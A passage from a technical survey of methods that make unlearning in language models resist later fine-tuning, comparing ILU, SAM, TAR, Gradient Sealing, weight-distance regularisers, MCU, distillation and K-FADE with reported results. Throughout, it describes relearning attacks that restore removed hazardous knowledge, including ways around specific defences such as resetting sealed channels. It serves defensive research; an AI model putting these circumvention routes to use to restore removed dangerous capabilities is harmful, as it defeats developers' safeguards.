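ILU prevented nearly all the recovery seen with RMU, and the models still learned the new tasks normally. The protection extended beyond arithmetic. Excluding GSM8K, WMDP accuracy averaged 58% with RMU and 35% with the arithmetic-only version of ILU. ILU's advantage over NPO was nine points during fine-tuning, but four of those points existed before fine-tuning began. The NPO models were also weakly unlearned, with accuracy well above chance.

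Adding more datasets did not help. Wang and colleagues suggest that optimisation becomes harder because the unlearning update has to satisfy several fine-tuning tasks at once. Using the forget set as D worked less well than using arithmetic data. The penalty can then conflict with unlearning, since better predictions on the forget set may reduce the slope. The penalty strength, λ, also needs tuning. A value of 0.05 gave little protection against fine-tuning, while values above 0.1 could weaken the initial forgetting.

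ILU's benefit may depend on the model and how long it is fine-tuned. Ordinary RMU lost most of its effect here, but *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* found that it largely withstood 250 steps of unrelated fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-14B, so ILU would have had little recovery to prevent there.

On MUSE news, ILU protected against the return of exact passages much better than against the return of facts. For the model unlearned with NPO, fine-tuning on the pronoun task raised word-for-word recall from 3 to 57, almost the value of 58 before unlearning. With ILU, recall stayed at 0. After the same fine-tuning, the score for knowledge of the articles was 49 with ILU and 65 with NPO.

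### What fine-tuning does to the unlearning update

To explain ILU's resistance, Wang and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the unlearning update and the weight change during later fine-tuning. A value of 1 means the two have the same direction, −1 means opposite directions and 0 means they are perpendicular.

The cosine between the unlearning update and the later fine-tuning update was −0.41 for NPO and 0.09 for NPO with ILU. Fine-tuning therefore partly reversed NPO's update but moved almost at right angles to the update from NPO with ILU. For example, if each unlearning update has length 1 and fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.5, the weights move back about 0.2 along the direction of NPO's update, but forward about 0.05 along the direction of the update with ILU.

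This matches the recovery results, but it does not prove that the angle caused them. The cosine treats all weights alike, although a small change to a few important weights can restore more knowledge than a large change elsewhere. Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge without reversing the unlearning update if it teaches the model another way to produce the same answers.

### SAM and ILU against forget-set text

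Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on 60 forget-set examples for one pass. Fan and colleagues had used the same base model, number of examples and number of passes, so SAM and ILU can be compared directly. The table gives WMDP accuracy before and after relearning in both studies.

| Method | Fan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% → 63% | 48% → 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% → 55% | 44% → 46% |
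| NPO with ILU | not tested | 44% → 50% |
| RMU | 34% → 64% | 32% → 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% → 60% | 34% → 40% |
| RMU with ILU | not tested | 32% → 46% |

SAM resisted this attack better than ILU, which fits their designs. SAM trains the model to withstand the weight change that most directly reverses forgetting, while this version of ILU trains it to withstand only fine-tuning on arithmetic. Although ILU's training did not simulate relearning hazardous material, the ILU model still recovered much less of that material than the ordinary RMU model.

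The two studies report different levels of protection from SAM. RMU with SAM scored 34% in both before relearning, but afterwards it scored 60% in one and 40% in the other. The teams share several members, so differences between laboratories are unlikely to explain the gap, but their unlearning settings differed. For example, Fan and colleagues ran NPO for 125 steps, while Wang and colleagues ran it for 2,000 and chose the model whose general performance was closest to the original. A result from one configuration may therefore not hold in another, so developers would need to test SAM on their own unlearned model.

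### Simulating fine-tuning during unlearning

Meta-learning trains a model for how it will behave after further training. Applied to unlearning, it minimises the forget loss at the weights that a simulated fine-tuning run would produce:

U(θ after K fine-tuning steps) + λ × R(θ)

In each update, the developer copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy for K steps to simulate later fine-tuning, measures how much forgotten knowledge has returned, and changes the current weights so that less would return next time. The retain loss applies to the model before simulated fine-tuning, because that is the model people will use.

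The last stage is the most expensive. Suppose that the simulation takes one step of size α, from θ to θ′ = θ − αg_S, where g_S is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of U(θ′) with respect to the starting weights is

(I − αH) × (gradient of U at θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. For K steps, the formula contains K such factors, and calculating them exactly means tracing the effect of the starting weights through the whole simulated run. A first-order approximation ignores H and applies the gradient from the fine-tuned copy directly to the starting weights. Even then, an update that simulates 50 fine-tuning steps takes 52 gradient calculations instead of two.

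SAM can be seen as a very short version of meta-learning. It takes one temporary step in the direction that most increases the forget loss, while meta-learning follows a training run. Meta-learning can therefore prepare the model for larger weight changes, but only along the kinds of paths the developer simulates. A customer who uses a different dataset, learning rate or optimiser may move the weights along a path the developer did not simulate.

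In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), the best-known method of this kind. TAR, which was intended for models with public weights, simulates attempts to restore harmful capabilities. Independent testers later found weaker protection than the original results suggested, particularly when they changed the fine-tuning settings.

Wang and colleagues compared TAR with ILU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same six ordinary tasks as before. They also included latent adversarial training (LAT), which makes unlearning resist changes to the model's internal activations. The original model scored 72% on WMDP and 62% on MMLU.

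| Method | WMDP accuracy before fine-tuning | WMDP accuracy during fine-tuning | MMLU before fine-tuning | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 27% | 39% | 57% | 15 minutes |
| LAT | 28% | 36% | 58% | 21 minutes |
| TAR | 28% | 30% | 59% | 7,442 minutes |
| NPO with ILU | 27% | 30% | 58% | 118 minutes |

TAR and ILU gave the same protection, but TAR took about five days to train and ILU took two hours. ILU was almost eight times slower than NPO. All four methods lost between three and six points on MMLU, so TAR's disadvantage was the extra computation rather than a greater loss of general ability. The comparison used only harmless tasks, so it does not show which method would better resist an attacker with hazardous data, the threat TAR was designed for.

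MUDMAN (2025) combines Disruption Masking with meta-learning and normalisation of the unlearning gradients. The MUDMAN paper reports better results than TAR's, but its tests do not establish resistance to fine-tuning runs unlike those it used. Simulated fine-tuning also still adds computation.

### Gradient Sealing

The methods above start with a model that has knowledge to remove. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also try to stop a model from learning a forbidden capability it may never have had. They assume an attacker has the weights and new training data, and can choose the training procedure. The attack succeeds if the model's gain in the forbidden capability exceeds a set limit while the model remains useful for other purposes. The defender has only a sample of data from the forbidden field and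 does not know which examples the attacker will use.

Their analysis begins with one fine-tuning step of size η. Let S be a score for the forbidden capability and g_A the gradient of the attacker's training loss. Suppose that only certain directions in weight space affect S to first order, and let P be the part of g_A that lies in those directions. Then

increase in S ≤ η × L × ‖P‖ + terms of order η²

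where L limits how fast S can change as the weights move. If L is 2, η is 0.01 and ‖P‖ is 5, the first-order increase is at most 0.1. Reducing ‖P‖ to 0.5 lowers that limit to 0.01.

A model's current score does not determine ‖P‖, so two models can perform equally badly on forbidden questions but learn the answers at very different rates. The bound covers only one small step, however, and later steps can increase the gradient again.

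Li and colleagues tested this distinction on TOFU with Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model they had fine-tuned only on the authors to be retained. For each of 20 other authors, they gave four facts to the defender and eight to the attacker, and held out the remaining eight. They applied four unlearning methods to the defender's facts, then fine-tuned the models on the attacker's facts.

The results are reported as extraction strength, which is higher when a model can complete an answer from a shorter part of it. The attack raised the score from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU. The attacker trained on the same facts that were scored, so the scores measure how easily the models learned new material, not how much hidden knowledge returned.

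In a second experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the parts of the network through which this learning happened. They fine-tuned a temporary copy of the model on the defender's facts and recorded which channels (individual internal units) changed most. They then ran the attack separately on the original model. The channels that changed most in the copy also tended to change most during the attack, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (1 would mean identical rankings).

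They then repeated the attack while blocking gradients through the 10% of channels in each layer that they had identified using the temporary copy. The attacker's gain fell by 24%, more than when they blocked the same number of random channels, which supports the claim that the identified channels contribute to learning the forbidden facts. But about three-quarters of the gain remained, and the experiment required control of the attacker's training, which a developer would not have after release.

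Gradient Sealing tries to build a similar block into the model itself. It first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on the defender's sample and finds the channels whose inputs rise most. It then trains the original weights with three loss terms. One pushes the inputs of the selected channels far below zero on forbidden text, another suppresses forbidden answers, and the third preserves normal performance.

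The block works because of the activation function, which converts each channel's input into its output. ReLU, a common one, outputs zero for every negative input, so small changes to a negative input have no effect and no gradient passes through. Smoother versions let through a very small gradient when the input is strongly negative. The slope of SiLU, for instance, is 0.5 at an input of 0 but about −0.0004 at −10, so a fine-tuning signal that passes through a channel at −10 is more than a thousand times weaker than at 0.

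This takes less computation than penalising the attacker's gradient directly, which would require second derivatives. It adds the preliminary fine-tuning run and one loss term. Li and colleagues report that the method resisted later acquisition better than existing unlearning methods on WMDP and TOFU in several model families. They also suggest it might strengthen the removal of knowledge a model already has.

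The block's design has possible weaknesses. Fine-tuning can still use channels that the temporary copy did not identify, and training earlier layers could raise the sealed channels' inputs until gradients pass through again. Someone with the weights could also reset the sealed channels before fine-tuning, much like the bias reset in *Hidden not Deleted*. The method appeared in September 2026, so independent groups have had little time to try such attacks.

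## Regularisers that move the model further from its original state

If unlearning changes a model only slightly, later fine-tuning has only a small change to undo. SAM and invariance regularisation leave the model close to its original state but are meant to make it less sensitive to later weight changes. Another approach is to move the model so far from that state that ordinary fine-tuning no longer brings it back. Researchers have done this by pushing the weights away from their original values, by redirecting the changes in the model's representations, and by training a new or partly randomised network on the unlearned model's outputs.

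### Weight distance and linear mode connectivity

The simplest measure of how far a model has moved is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each weight's original and current values.

Linear mode connectivity concerns the models that lie between them. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) writes the straight line from weights θ_A to weights θ_B as

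φ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

where t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two models. If the loss stays low all along the line, the models are linearly connected. If it rises sharply in between, there is a barrier. When the original and unlearned models are connected, fine-tuning can move the weights back without passing through a region where the model performs badly.

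Siddiqui and colleagues applied both measures to the ResNet-18 classifiers from which they had unlearned atypical airplanes. SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers moved the weights only a short distance, and fine-tuning on the retain set alone undid nearly all of their forgetting. More of the forgetting survived with two methods that shrink the weights while training on the retain set, which also moved the weights further.

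The barriers followed a similar pattern. Accuracy stayed high on the line between the original model and the SCRUB model, but fell on the lines to the two weight-shrinking models. It also fell on the line to the retrained reference, even though the reference had started from the same random weights as the original. L2 distance predicted resistance more reliably than the barriers did.

### Three methods for moving the weights

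Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase the distance or create a barrier. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains the model on the retain set. With ResNet-18's 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model by about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66.

Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly. Its loss has the form

loss = (retain loss at θ) − λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖

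where θ₀ denotes the original weights and λ sets the strength of the push.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) tries to create a barrier by making the model halfway back to the original perform badly:

loss = (retain loss at θ) − 0.001 × (loss on retain and forget examples at (θ + θ₀)/2)

It ignores the second term whenever the loss at the midpoint exceeds 50, which stops that term from growing without limit.

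Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg don't use the forget set. They disturb the whole network and train it on the retain set, so the model forgets whatever that training doesn't restore. This worked in an experiment where the retain set was the other 49,500 training images. Language model developers usually train on a small sample of retention data, so these methods might also remove knowledge that the sample doesn't cover.

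On CIFAR-10, both methods resisted recovery far better than the earlier ones. CBFT was less effective. Using Weight Dist Reg or CBFT as a second phase after another unlearning method also made the forgetting substantially more durable, unless the first phase was Weight Distortion, which already resisted recovery. TAR added no resistance when used this way. The methods that best resisted recovery also had the lowest accuracy on new test images.

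The ranking changed with the data and the model. On CIFAR-100, CBFT showed significant resistance. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable when Siddiqui and colleagues reused their ResNet-18 settings on ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights. The model's accuracy on both test and forgotten images was also higher than usual before relearning, so the regularisation was probably too weak for the larger network. A developer would need to retune the method for each model.

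### Whether distance causes the resistance

Weight Dist Reg provides some evidence that distance from the original model matters, since adding a reward for that distance made forgetting more durable. But the method also lowered test accuracy and retrained much of the network on retain data, and either change could account for part of the added durability.

Moving a model's weights far from their original values cannot by itself prevent recovery. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* notes that reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but preserves the function it computes. Reordering the SCRUB model's neurons could therefore move its weights far from the original ones, but fine-tuning would restore the forgotten images just as quickly, because it would make the same changes to the reordered weights.

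A barrier also doesn't prove that two models have learned different things. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that two models are usually linearly connected only if they share the early part of their training or their neurons have first been matched up. Two models trained separately on the same full dataset could therefore have a barrier between them. The barrier between the original classifier and the retrained reference may reflect their separate training more than the absence of airplanes from the reference's training data. A barrier isn't enough to make forgetting durable, either. On CIFAR-10, CBFT produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights a relatively short distance, and its forgetting was less durable than that of the two distance-based methods.

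Some evidence also comes from language models. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces REPO, a method for stopping a model from producing toxic text. REPO changed the weights much more than NPO did, especially from the middle layers onwards, and resisted relearning better. However, the methods also differ in that REPO acts directly on the model's internal representations, so the larger weight change may not fully explain the better resistance.

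*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that where the weights change matters as well as how much. A large update damages the model without making the forgetting durable if it falls mostly on weights that other knowledge needs, while a small one can last if it falls on the weights that matter most to the forgotten knowledge. The paper proposes a score, the forget-retain alignment gap, that uses the location of the update to predict how well the forgetting will resist fine-tuning, without running a fine-tuning attack. It also doesn't count a model as robust if its general ability has collapsed, which is useful when judging methods that disturb every weight.

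### Minor Component Unlearning

Where a change falls within a model's representations also seems to matter. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and applied principal component analysis to the outputs of its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each word separately. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounted for the rest.

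They then measured how much of the change along each component relearning reversed:

recovery ratio = ((h_u − h_r) · v) ÷ ((h_u − h_o) · v)

Here v is the direction of the component, and h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. A ratio of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change along that component, and 0 means that it reversed none of it. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes but much less of the change along minor components. NPO and RMU produced the same pattern.

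Xiao and colleagues explain this by what the components represent. Dominant components reflect features that many texts share, such as topic and grammar. During fine-tuning, different examples push the model in similar directions along these components, which also affects facts that the examples don't contain. Minor components reflect details of individual examples, so the pushes differ and largely cancel out. Their simplified mathematical model gives

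recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant component, 30 steps reverse 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, the same 30 steps reverse only 3%. The derivation assumes that the activations change almost linearly as the weights move, and that the relearning text has the same dominant components as the forget set. It therefore describes an attack with related text better than fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

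Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) prevents the forget loss from acting on the dominant components. Before unlearning, the developer calculates the average activation on the forget set and the leading principal components. At each step, MCU removes these K directions from the current activation h:

P(h) = h − Σ (h · vₖ)vₖ

For RMU, the forget loss then becomes ‖P(h) − cu‖², where cu is RMU's fixed random vector. Shifting h along a dominant component no longer lowers this loss, so the model has to shift h along minor components.

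Xiao and colleagues also added MCU to MLP Breaking, which trains the outputs of the MLP blocks to be perpendicular to their original values. Some runs also used collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), an earlier technique that removes dominant components from each weight update rather than from the loss.

They used Deeb and Roger's test, fine-tuning the model on 80% of the forget set and scoring it on the other 20%. The table gives the average probability assigned to the correct answer before relearning and at its peak during relearning. Guessing would give about 25%.

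| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Event years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
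| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

MCU gave little protection without CIR. CIR made a much larger difference, and adding MCU to it lowered accuracy after relearning by a further three to nine points, so MCU is best regarded as an addition to CIR. CIR and MCU together had the lowest final accuracy on biology and event years, but CIR with SAM did better on cybersecurity.

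Some of these models started from different accuracies, which makes the size of the rise hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared versions with nearly equal accuracy before relearning. On cybersecurity, both started at about 24%, and relearning raised the model with CIR alone to 38.9% and the model with both CIR and MCU to 32.6%. On biology, the scores after relearning were 29.6% with CIR alone and 25.4% with both.

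A separate experiment tested whether it matters which components the method removes from the loss. On cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when 32 leading directions were removed, compared with 36.9% for 32 middle components and 37.6% for 32 random directions. This supports the claim that avoiding dominant components helps. On biology, accuracy after relearning rose to 35.4% when Xiao and colleagues did not remove the average activation, a worse result than with CIR alone.

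The two WMDP sets contained only 203 and 144 questions, and a fifth of each is about 41 and 29, so small differences between methods could be noise. However, adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR also lowered WMDP accuracy after relearning by five to nine points on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, so the overall benefit is less likely to be due to chance.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack designed for this kind of defence, in which they fine-tuned the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activations on the 80% portion. Accuracy on the remaining cybersecurity questions reached 58.6% with gradient ascent, 35.8% with CIR and 28.7% with CIR and MCU. This is a demanding test of the mechanism, but a real attacker with access to the original model would have no reason to repair the unlearned one.

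### Distilling the unlearned model into new weights

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used it to separate a model's outputs from the history of its weights.

They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean text, where Korean was the ability to be removed, and trained a reference model from scratch on English alone. They then trained two students to match the reference's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the reference almost perfectly.

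During 500 steps of fine-tuning on Korean, with the most effective of ten learning rates, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned the language quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the reference. The same happened with a 300-million-parameter model made to forget multiplication and division. Forgetting therefore isn't durable if the student's starting weights still contain the knowledge, even when the student perfectly imitates a model that never had it.

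In practice, a developer has no retrained reference to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead, in a procedure they called Unlearn-and-Distill. They unlearned with GradDiff, RMU or maximum entropy (which makes the model's predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible), then trained a randomly initialised student on the unlearned model's outputs. The suppressed ability had little effect on the outputs the student learned from. All the distilled models relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as resistant to relearning as the reference.

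Distillation helped less when the teacher was worse. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while the maximum-entropy teacher had 80% and 1.3%. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the maximum-entropy teacher.

Distilling into random weights took as many training steps as the original training, so it saved no computation over retraining. But unlike retraining, it doesn't require a developer to find every forget-set document in the training corpus. Unlearning used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the original training data, and distillation used unlabelled text.

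To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, β sets its scale, and α determines how much of the unlearned model to discard. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α = 0, and from random weights when α = 1 and β = 1. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a related process that repeatedly blends the current weights with randomly initialised ones.

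Raising α slowed relearning but required more distillation to repair the student. An α of 0.2 noticeably helped for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as the retrained reference and used 60–80% of retraining's computation. Changing β usually had much less effect than changing α, which suggests durability depends more on how much of the old network remains than on how far random noise moves it.

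In these two experiments, UNDO also stayed much closer to the reference than SAM or RepNoise did after 500 relearning steps. Its results were weaker on WMDP, where Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B. UNDO made both RMU and maximum entropy more resistant to relearning across biology and cybersecurity, but it balanced general ability and resistance about as well as the other robust methods did.

The likely reason is too little distillation. Lee and colleagues used 300 million tokens (words or word pieces), 0.015% of the amount used in the model's original training. They had to keep α at 0.25 because more damage was too hard to repair. The procedure lowered MMLU accuracy from 55% to 49% at this setting, and to 25%, the level of guessing, at α = 0.6. In the Korean experiment, an α of 0.6 had required about 35% of the original training data. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be 700 billion tokens,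 more than 2,000 times as many as they used.

### Costs and model sizes

The table compares the three approaches. The MCU row refers to its combination with MLP Breaking and CIR.

| Approach | Computation | General ability | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-distance methods | About 2.5 hours, against 3 for the original training | Lowest test accuracy among the most resistant methods | Image classifiers with 11 and 21 million weights |
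| MCU | 1.5 to 2.2 times as many steps as CIR alone in the matched comparisons | MMLU down by 0.4 to 1.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B | Language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60–80% of retraining | Student trained to at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained abilities, or for one pass over the original data | Language models with 100 and 300 million parameters |
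| UNDO on WMDP | About 7 hours on one high-end graphics processor | MMLU about 5% lower on average | A language model with 2 billion parameters |

MCU is the only one of these approaches tested on language models of the size developers commonly customise, and it reduces general ability the least. The weight-distance methods save little time compared with retraining a small classifier, and their results do not show how they would affect a large language model with only a small retain set.

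Distillation provides the strongest evidence that forgetting can be almost as durable as it is with retraining, but this evidence comes only from small models, and the method takes almost as much compute as retraining. It makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because adding an unlearning step before that distillation takes comparatively little extra compute.

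## Refreshing the forgetting during and after later training

A developer that keeps control of the weights can let fine-tuning weaken the forgetting and then restore it before anyone uses the model, so the forgetting doesn't have to survive every later change. Whether this is practical depends on how fast the knowledge returns, how much work each refresh takes, and whether unlearning new material brings back material unlearned earlier.

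### Four procedures

The most direct procedure is to rerun the original unlearning method after fine-tuning, then test the model before serving it. This requires the fine-tuned weights, a forget set (the original or a renewed one) and a retain set. The retain set should include examples of the new task, because unlearning could otherwise damage what the model learned in fine-tuning. Each fine-tuning job requires one more unlearning run, which took from 15 minutes to about two hours in Wang and colleagues' tests of NPO and ILU.

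An option that takes less compute is to save the unlearning update from the first run and add it to the weights after each fine-tuning job. This requires only the stored update and a model with the same architecture, with no gradients or forget set. The addition takes seconds, so most of the work is testing the result.

A developer that runs the fine-tuning itself can also insert forgetting steps, for example one after every nine steps on the new task. If both kinds of step take equally long, this adds about 11% to the computation. The developer needs the forget set throughout the run, and forgetting competes with learning the new task at every stage. In the nearest experiment, Peleg and colleagues removed four topics in succession, so the later training was itself unlearning rather than an ordinary task.

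Periodic retraining without the forget set leaves no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to restore, although new data can still teach the model the same facts again. It requires the whole training corpus, a way to find every forget-set document in it, and a full training run. Even for a small image classifier, *CUFG* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 84 minutes for retraining, compared with about 5 minutes for its unlearning method. Developers that train new models on a schedule could handle each request with approximate unlearning when it arrives, then leave all the accumulated forget sets out of the next training run.

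| Procedure | What the developer needs | Added cost | State of the forgetting during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun unlearning | Fine-tuned weights, forget set, retain set | One unlearning run per job | May lapse until the end |
| Re-apply a stored update | Fine-tuned weights, stored update | One addition per changed weight | May lapse until the end |
| Insert forgetting steps | Control of the training, forget set, usually a retain set | Extra steps throughout | Maintained if the steps are frequent and strong enough |
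| Retrain periodically | Training corpus with the forget set taken out | A full training run | No old knowledge to recover |

### The Gauss-Newton step in K-FADE

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stored update from K-FADE, their unlearning method, still works after fine-tuning. K-FADE looks for the weight change that suppresses forget-set text with the least effect on the model's other outputs.

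Let g_F again be the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set, which unlearning tries to raise. A small weight change δ raises that loss by about g_F · δ. K-FADE measures the side effects by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-word probabilities on the retain set move from their original values. This divergence is zero when δ is zero and can only increase from there, so it has no first-order term, and for small changes

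divergence ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

The Gauss-Newton matrix G describes how sensitive the retain-set outputs are to changes in the weights, singly and in combination. Among all weight changes with the same divergence, the one that raises the forget-set loss most points in the direction

G⁻¹g_F

Multiplying by the inverse of G shrinks the change where the retain set is sensitive and leaves it large elsewhere. Suppose a model has two weights, g_F is (1, 1), and G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Gradient ascent would change both weights by 0.05, raising the forget-set loss by 0.1 with a divergence of about 0.126. The Gauss-Newton step changes the first weight by about 0.001 and the second by 0.099, raising the forget-set loss by the same amount with a divergence of about 0.005.

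For a model with seven billion weights, G would have seven billion rows and columns. K-FADE therefore uses K-FAC, an approximation that treats each weight matrix separately and represents its part of G as a product of two much smaller matrices. K-FADE also adds a small constant to the diagonal of G, because G is often close to having no inverse. The constant also penalises large moves away from the original weights.

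McKinney and colleagues took only eight such steps on Zephyr-7B-beta, four on the WMDP biology texts and four on the cybersecurity texts. They changed feed-forward weights in layers 3 to 6 and used a single GPU. Biology accuracy fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, cybersecurity accuracy from 44.7% to 27.7%, and MMLU accuracy from 58.4% to 57.2%. RMU achieved nearly the same scores. The methods differed more on 30,000 ordinary instructions, where the average divergence from the original model was 0.029 per token for K-FADE and 0.053 for RMU. The K-FADE model still produced gibberish when asked a basic biology question, how a virus enters a host cell.

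The computation isn't always faster than retraining. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, fitting the most accurate version of the curvature estimate took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning stage. If the forget set came from a small fine-tuning dataset, the developer might therefore do better to repeat that stage without the forget set. The developer can reuse the estimate for many deletion requests on the same model, so later requests take much less computation. After substantial fine-tuning, though, an estimate made at the old weights may no longer describe the new model well.

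### Adding the update back after fine-tuning

The transfer rule in K-FADE is

refreshed weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − base weights)

The term in brackets is the unlearning update. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.44 after unlearning and 0.53 after fine-tuning, the rule sets it to 0.53 − 0.06, or 0.47. The rule comes from task arithmetic, which combines abilities by adding and subtracting weight changes. It works to the extent that the update still affects the fine-tuned model as it did the base model.

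To test the rule, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr models after unlearning with K-FADE, RMU or ELM, a method that steers the model towards harmless text on the forgotten topics. Each run used 1,600 examples, in 200 steps of eight, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The three datasets were Wikitext, non-hazardous biology papers from the WMDP retain set, and a small part of the biology forget set.

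Nearly all the lost WMDP biology accuracy returned within the 200 steps. Training on Wikitext alone restored the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE resisted training on Wikitext better, but not training on the related biology papers. Part of that resistance may come from the choice of test, because K-FADE had used Wikitext as its retain set and had limited changes to the model's outputs on such text. McKinney and colleagues conclude that their method does not protect models with public weights.

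Adding the stored update then lowered biology accuracy again, even in models fine-tuned directly on forget-set text. This restored only part of the forgetting, but K-FADE's update restored more than RMU's or ELM's did. The result suggests that providers that fine-tune on customers' data and keep the weights could recover some protection with almost no extra work.

McKinney and colleagues report no MMLU scores after re-application and don't measure whether the model kept what it learned in fine-tuning, so a fall in WMDP accuracy could come partly from general damage to the model. A provider would have to check performance on the customer's task separately before relying on the method.

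The choice of which model to fine-tune also matters. Adding the update after fine-tuning puts it into the model once if the provider started from the base weights, but twice if it started from the unlearned weights, as the account of the experiment suggests. The exception is if fine-tuning has already reversed the first copy, but judging by Wang and colleagues' angle measurements, much of that copy may remain. Under K-FADE's approximation, doubling a weight change quadruples the divergence on the retain set, so a provider that refreshes the same model repeatedly could accumulate a good deal of damage.

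Fine-tuning the base weights for every job avoids the accumulation, but the provider must keep a model that still has all the forgotten knowledge. Storing the update takes little space. K-FADE's WMDP update covers roughly 6.5% of Zephyr's weights, which would take up about a gigabyte at two bytes per weight.

### How often to refresh

If a developer refreshes the forgetting every 1,000 steps and the knowledge returns within 200, as in the result above, the model can answer the forgotten questions for at least 800 steps of every cycle, or 80% of the training.

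Keeping recovery below a limit throughout training would require much more frequent refreshes. In the K-FADE test, biology accuracy could recover by about 34 points. If it rose evenly over 200 steps, it would gain 0.17 points per step, and a limit of 5 points would allow only 29 steps between refreshes. Recovery may well be faster at the start, which would shorten the interval further. Rerunning a complete unlearning procedure that often would take far too much compute, so it would make more sense to include forgetting steps in the fine-tuning itself.

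For many providers, lapses in forgetting during fine-tuning don't matter. If nobody outside can query the model until fine-tuning ends, the provider can refresh the forgetting once at the end, test the model and then serve it. A developer that keeps updating a live model needs a refresh before each new version goes into service. Intermediate checkpoints also need one before customers or other teams can use them. It therefore usually makes more sense to schedule refreshes by release than by training step.

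Waiting until the end carries a risk when the developer relies on a stored update. A long fine-tuning run moves the weights further from those at which K-FADE calculated the update, so the update may work less well. McKinney and colleagues tested only 200 steps, while a customer's job may run for thousands. Rerunning unlearning is less affected by this problem because it calculates fresh gradients at the current weights. A developer could reasonably add the stored update first, since that takes almost no compute, and rerun unlearning if the model still fails the test.

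The figure of 200 steps also comes from one model and one set of training settings, and RMU lasted longer when Qwen2.5-14B was fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. To choose an interval, a developer could fine-tune a copy of its own model on the data it expects, score held-out facts every 20 steps and find where recovery exceeds the limit. It would then have to refresh the forgetting before that point.

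Neither the K-FADE experiment, which examined one re-application, nor the experiments on repeated unlearning described below directly tested refresh intervals. The advice on timing is therefore inferred from how fast knowledge returned. A direct test would fine-tune identical unlearned models for 2,000 steps and refresh them every 50, 200 or 1,000 steps or only once at the end, with the same total number of unlearning steps. It would compare recovery at every checkpoint, performance on the new task, and how well the final models withstand another round of fine-tuning. The last comparison is needed because frequent refreshes might make the forgetting more durable or might merely keep suppressing the knowledge.

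### Constraints on each training step

A developer could preserve the forgetting by blocking the parts of each training step that would restore the forgotten knowledge. CUFG and MAAT contain mechanisms that could do this, although both are methods for unlearning rather than for fine-tuning on a new task.

CUFG unlearns by training on the retain set and correcting the direction of the steps. It calculates the average gradient g_F on the forget set and the gradient g_R on the retain set, and measures the angle between them. If the angle is smaller than a chosen threshold, training on the retain set would also teach the forget set, so CUFG replaces g_R with

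½(g_R − g_F)

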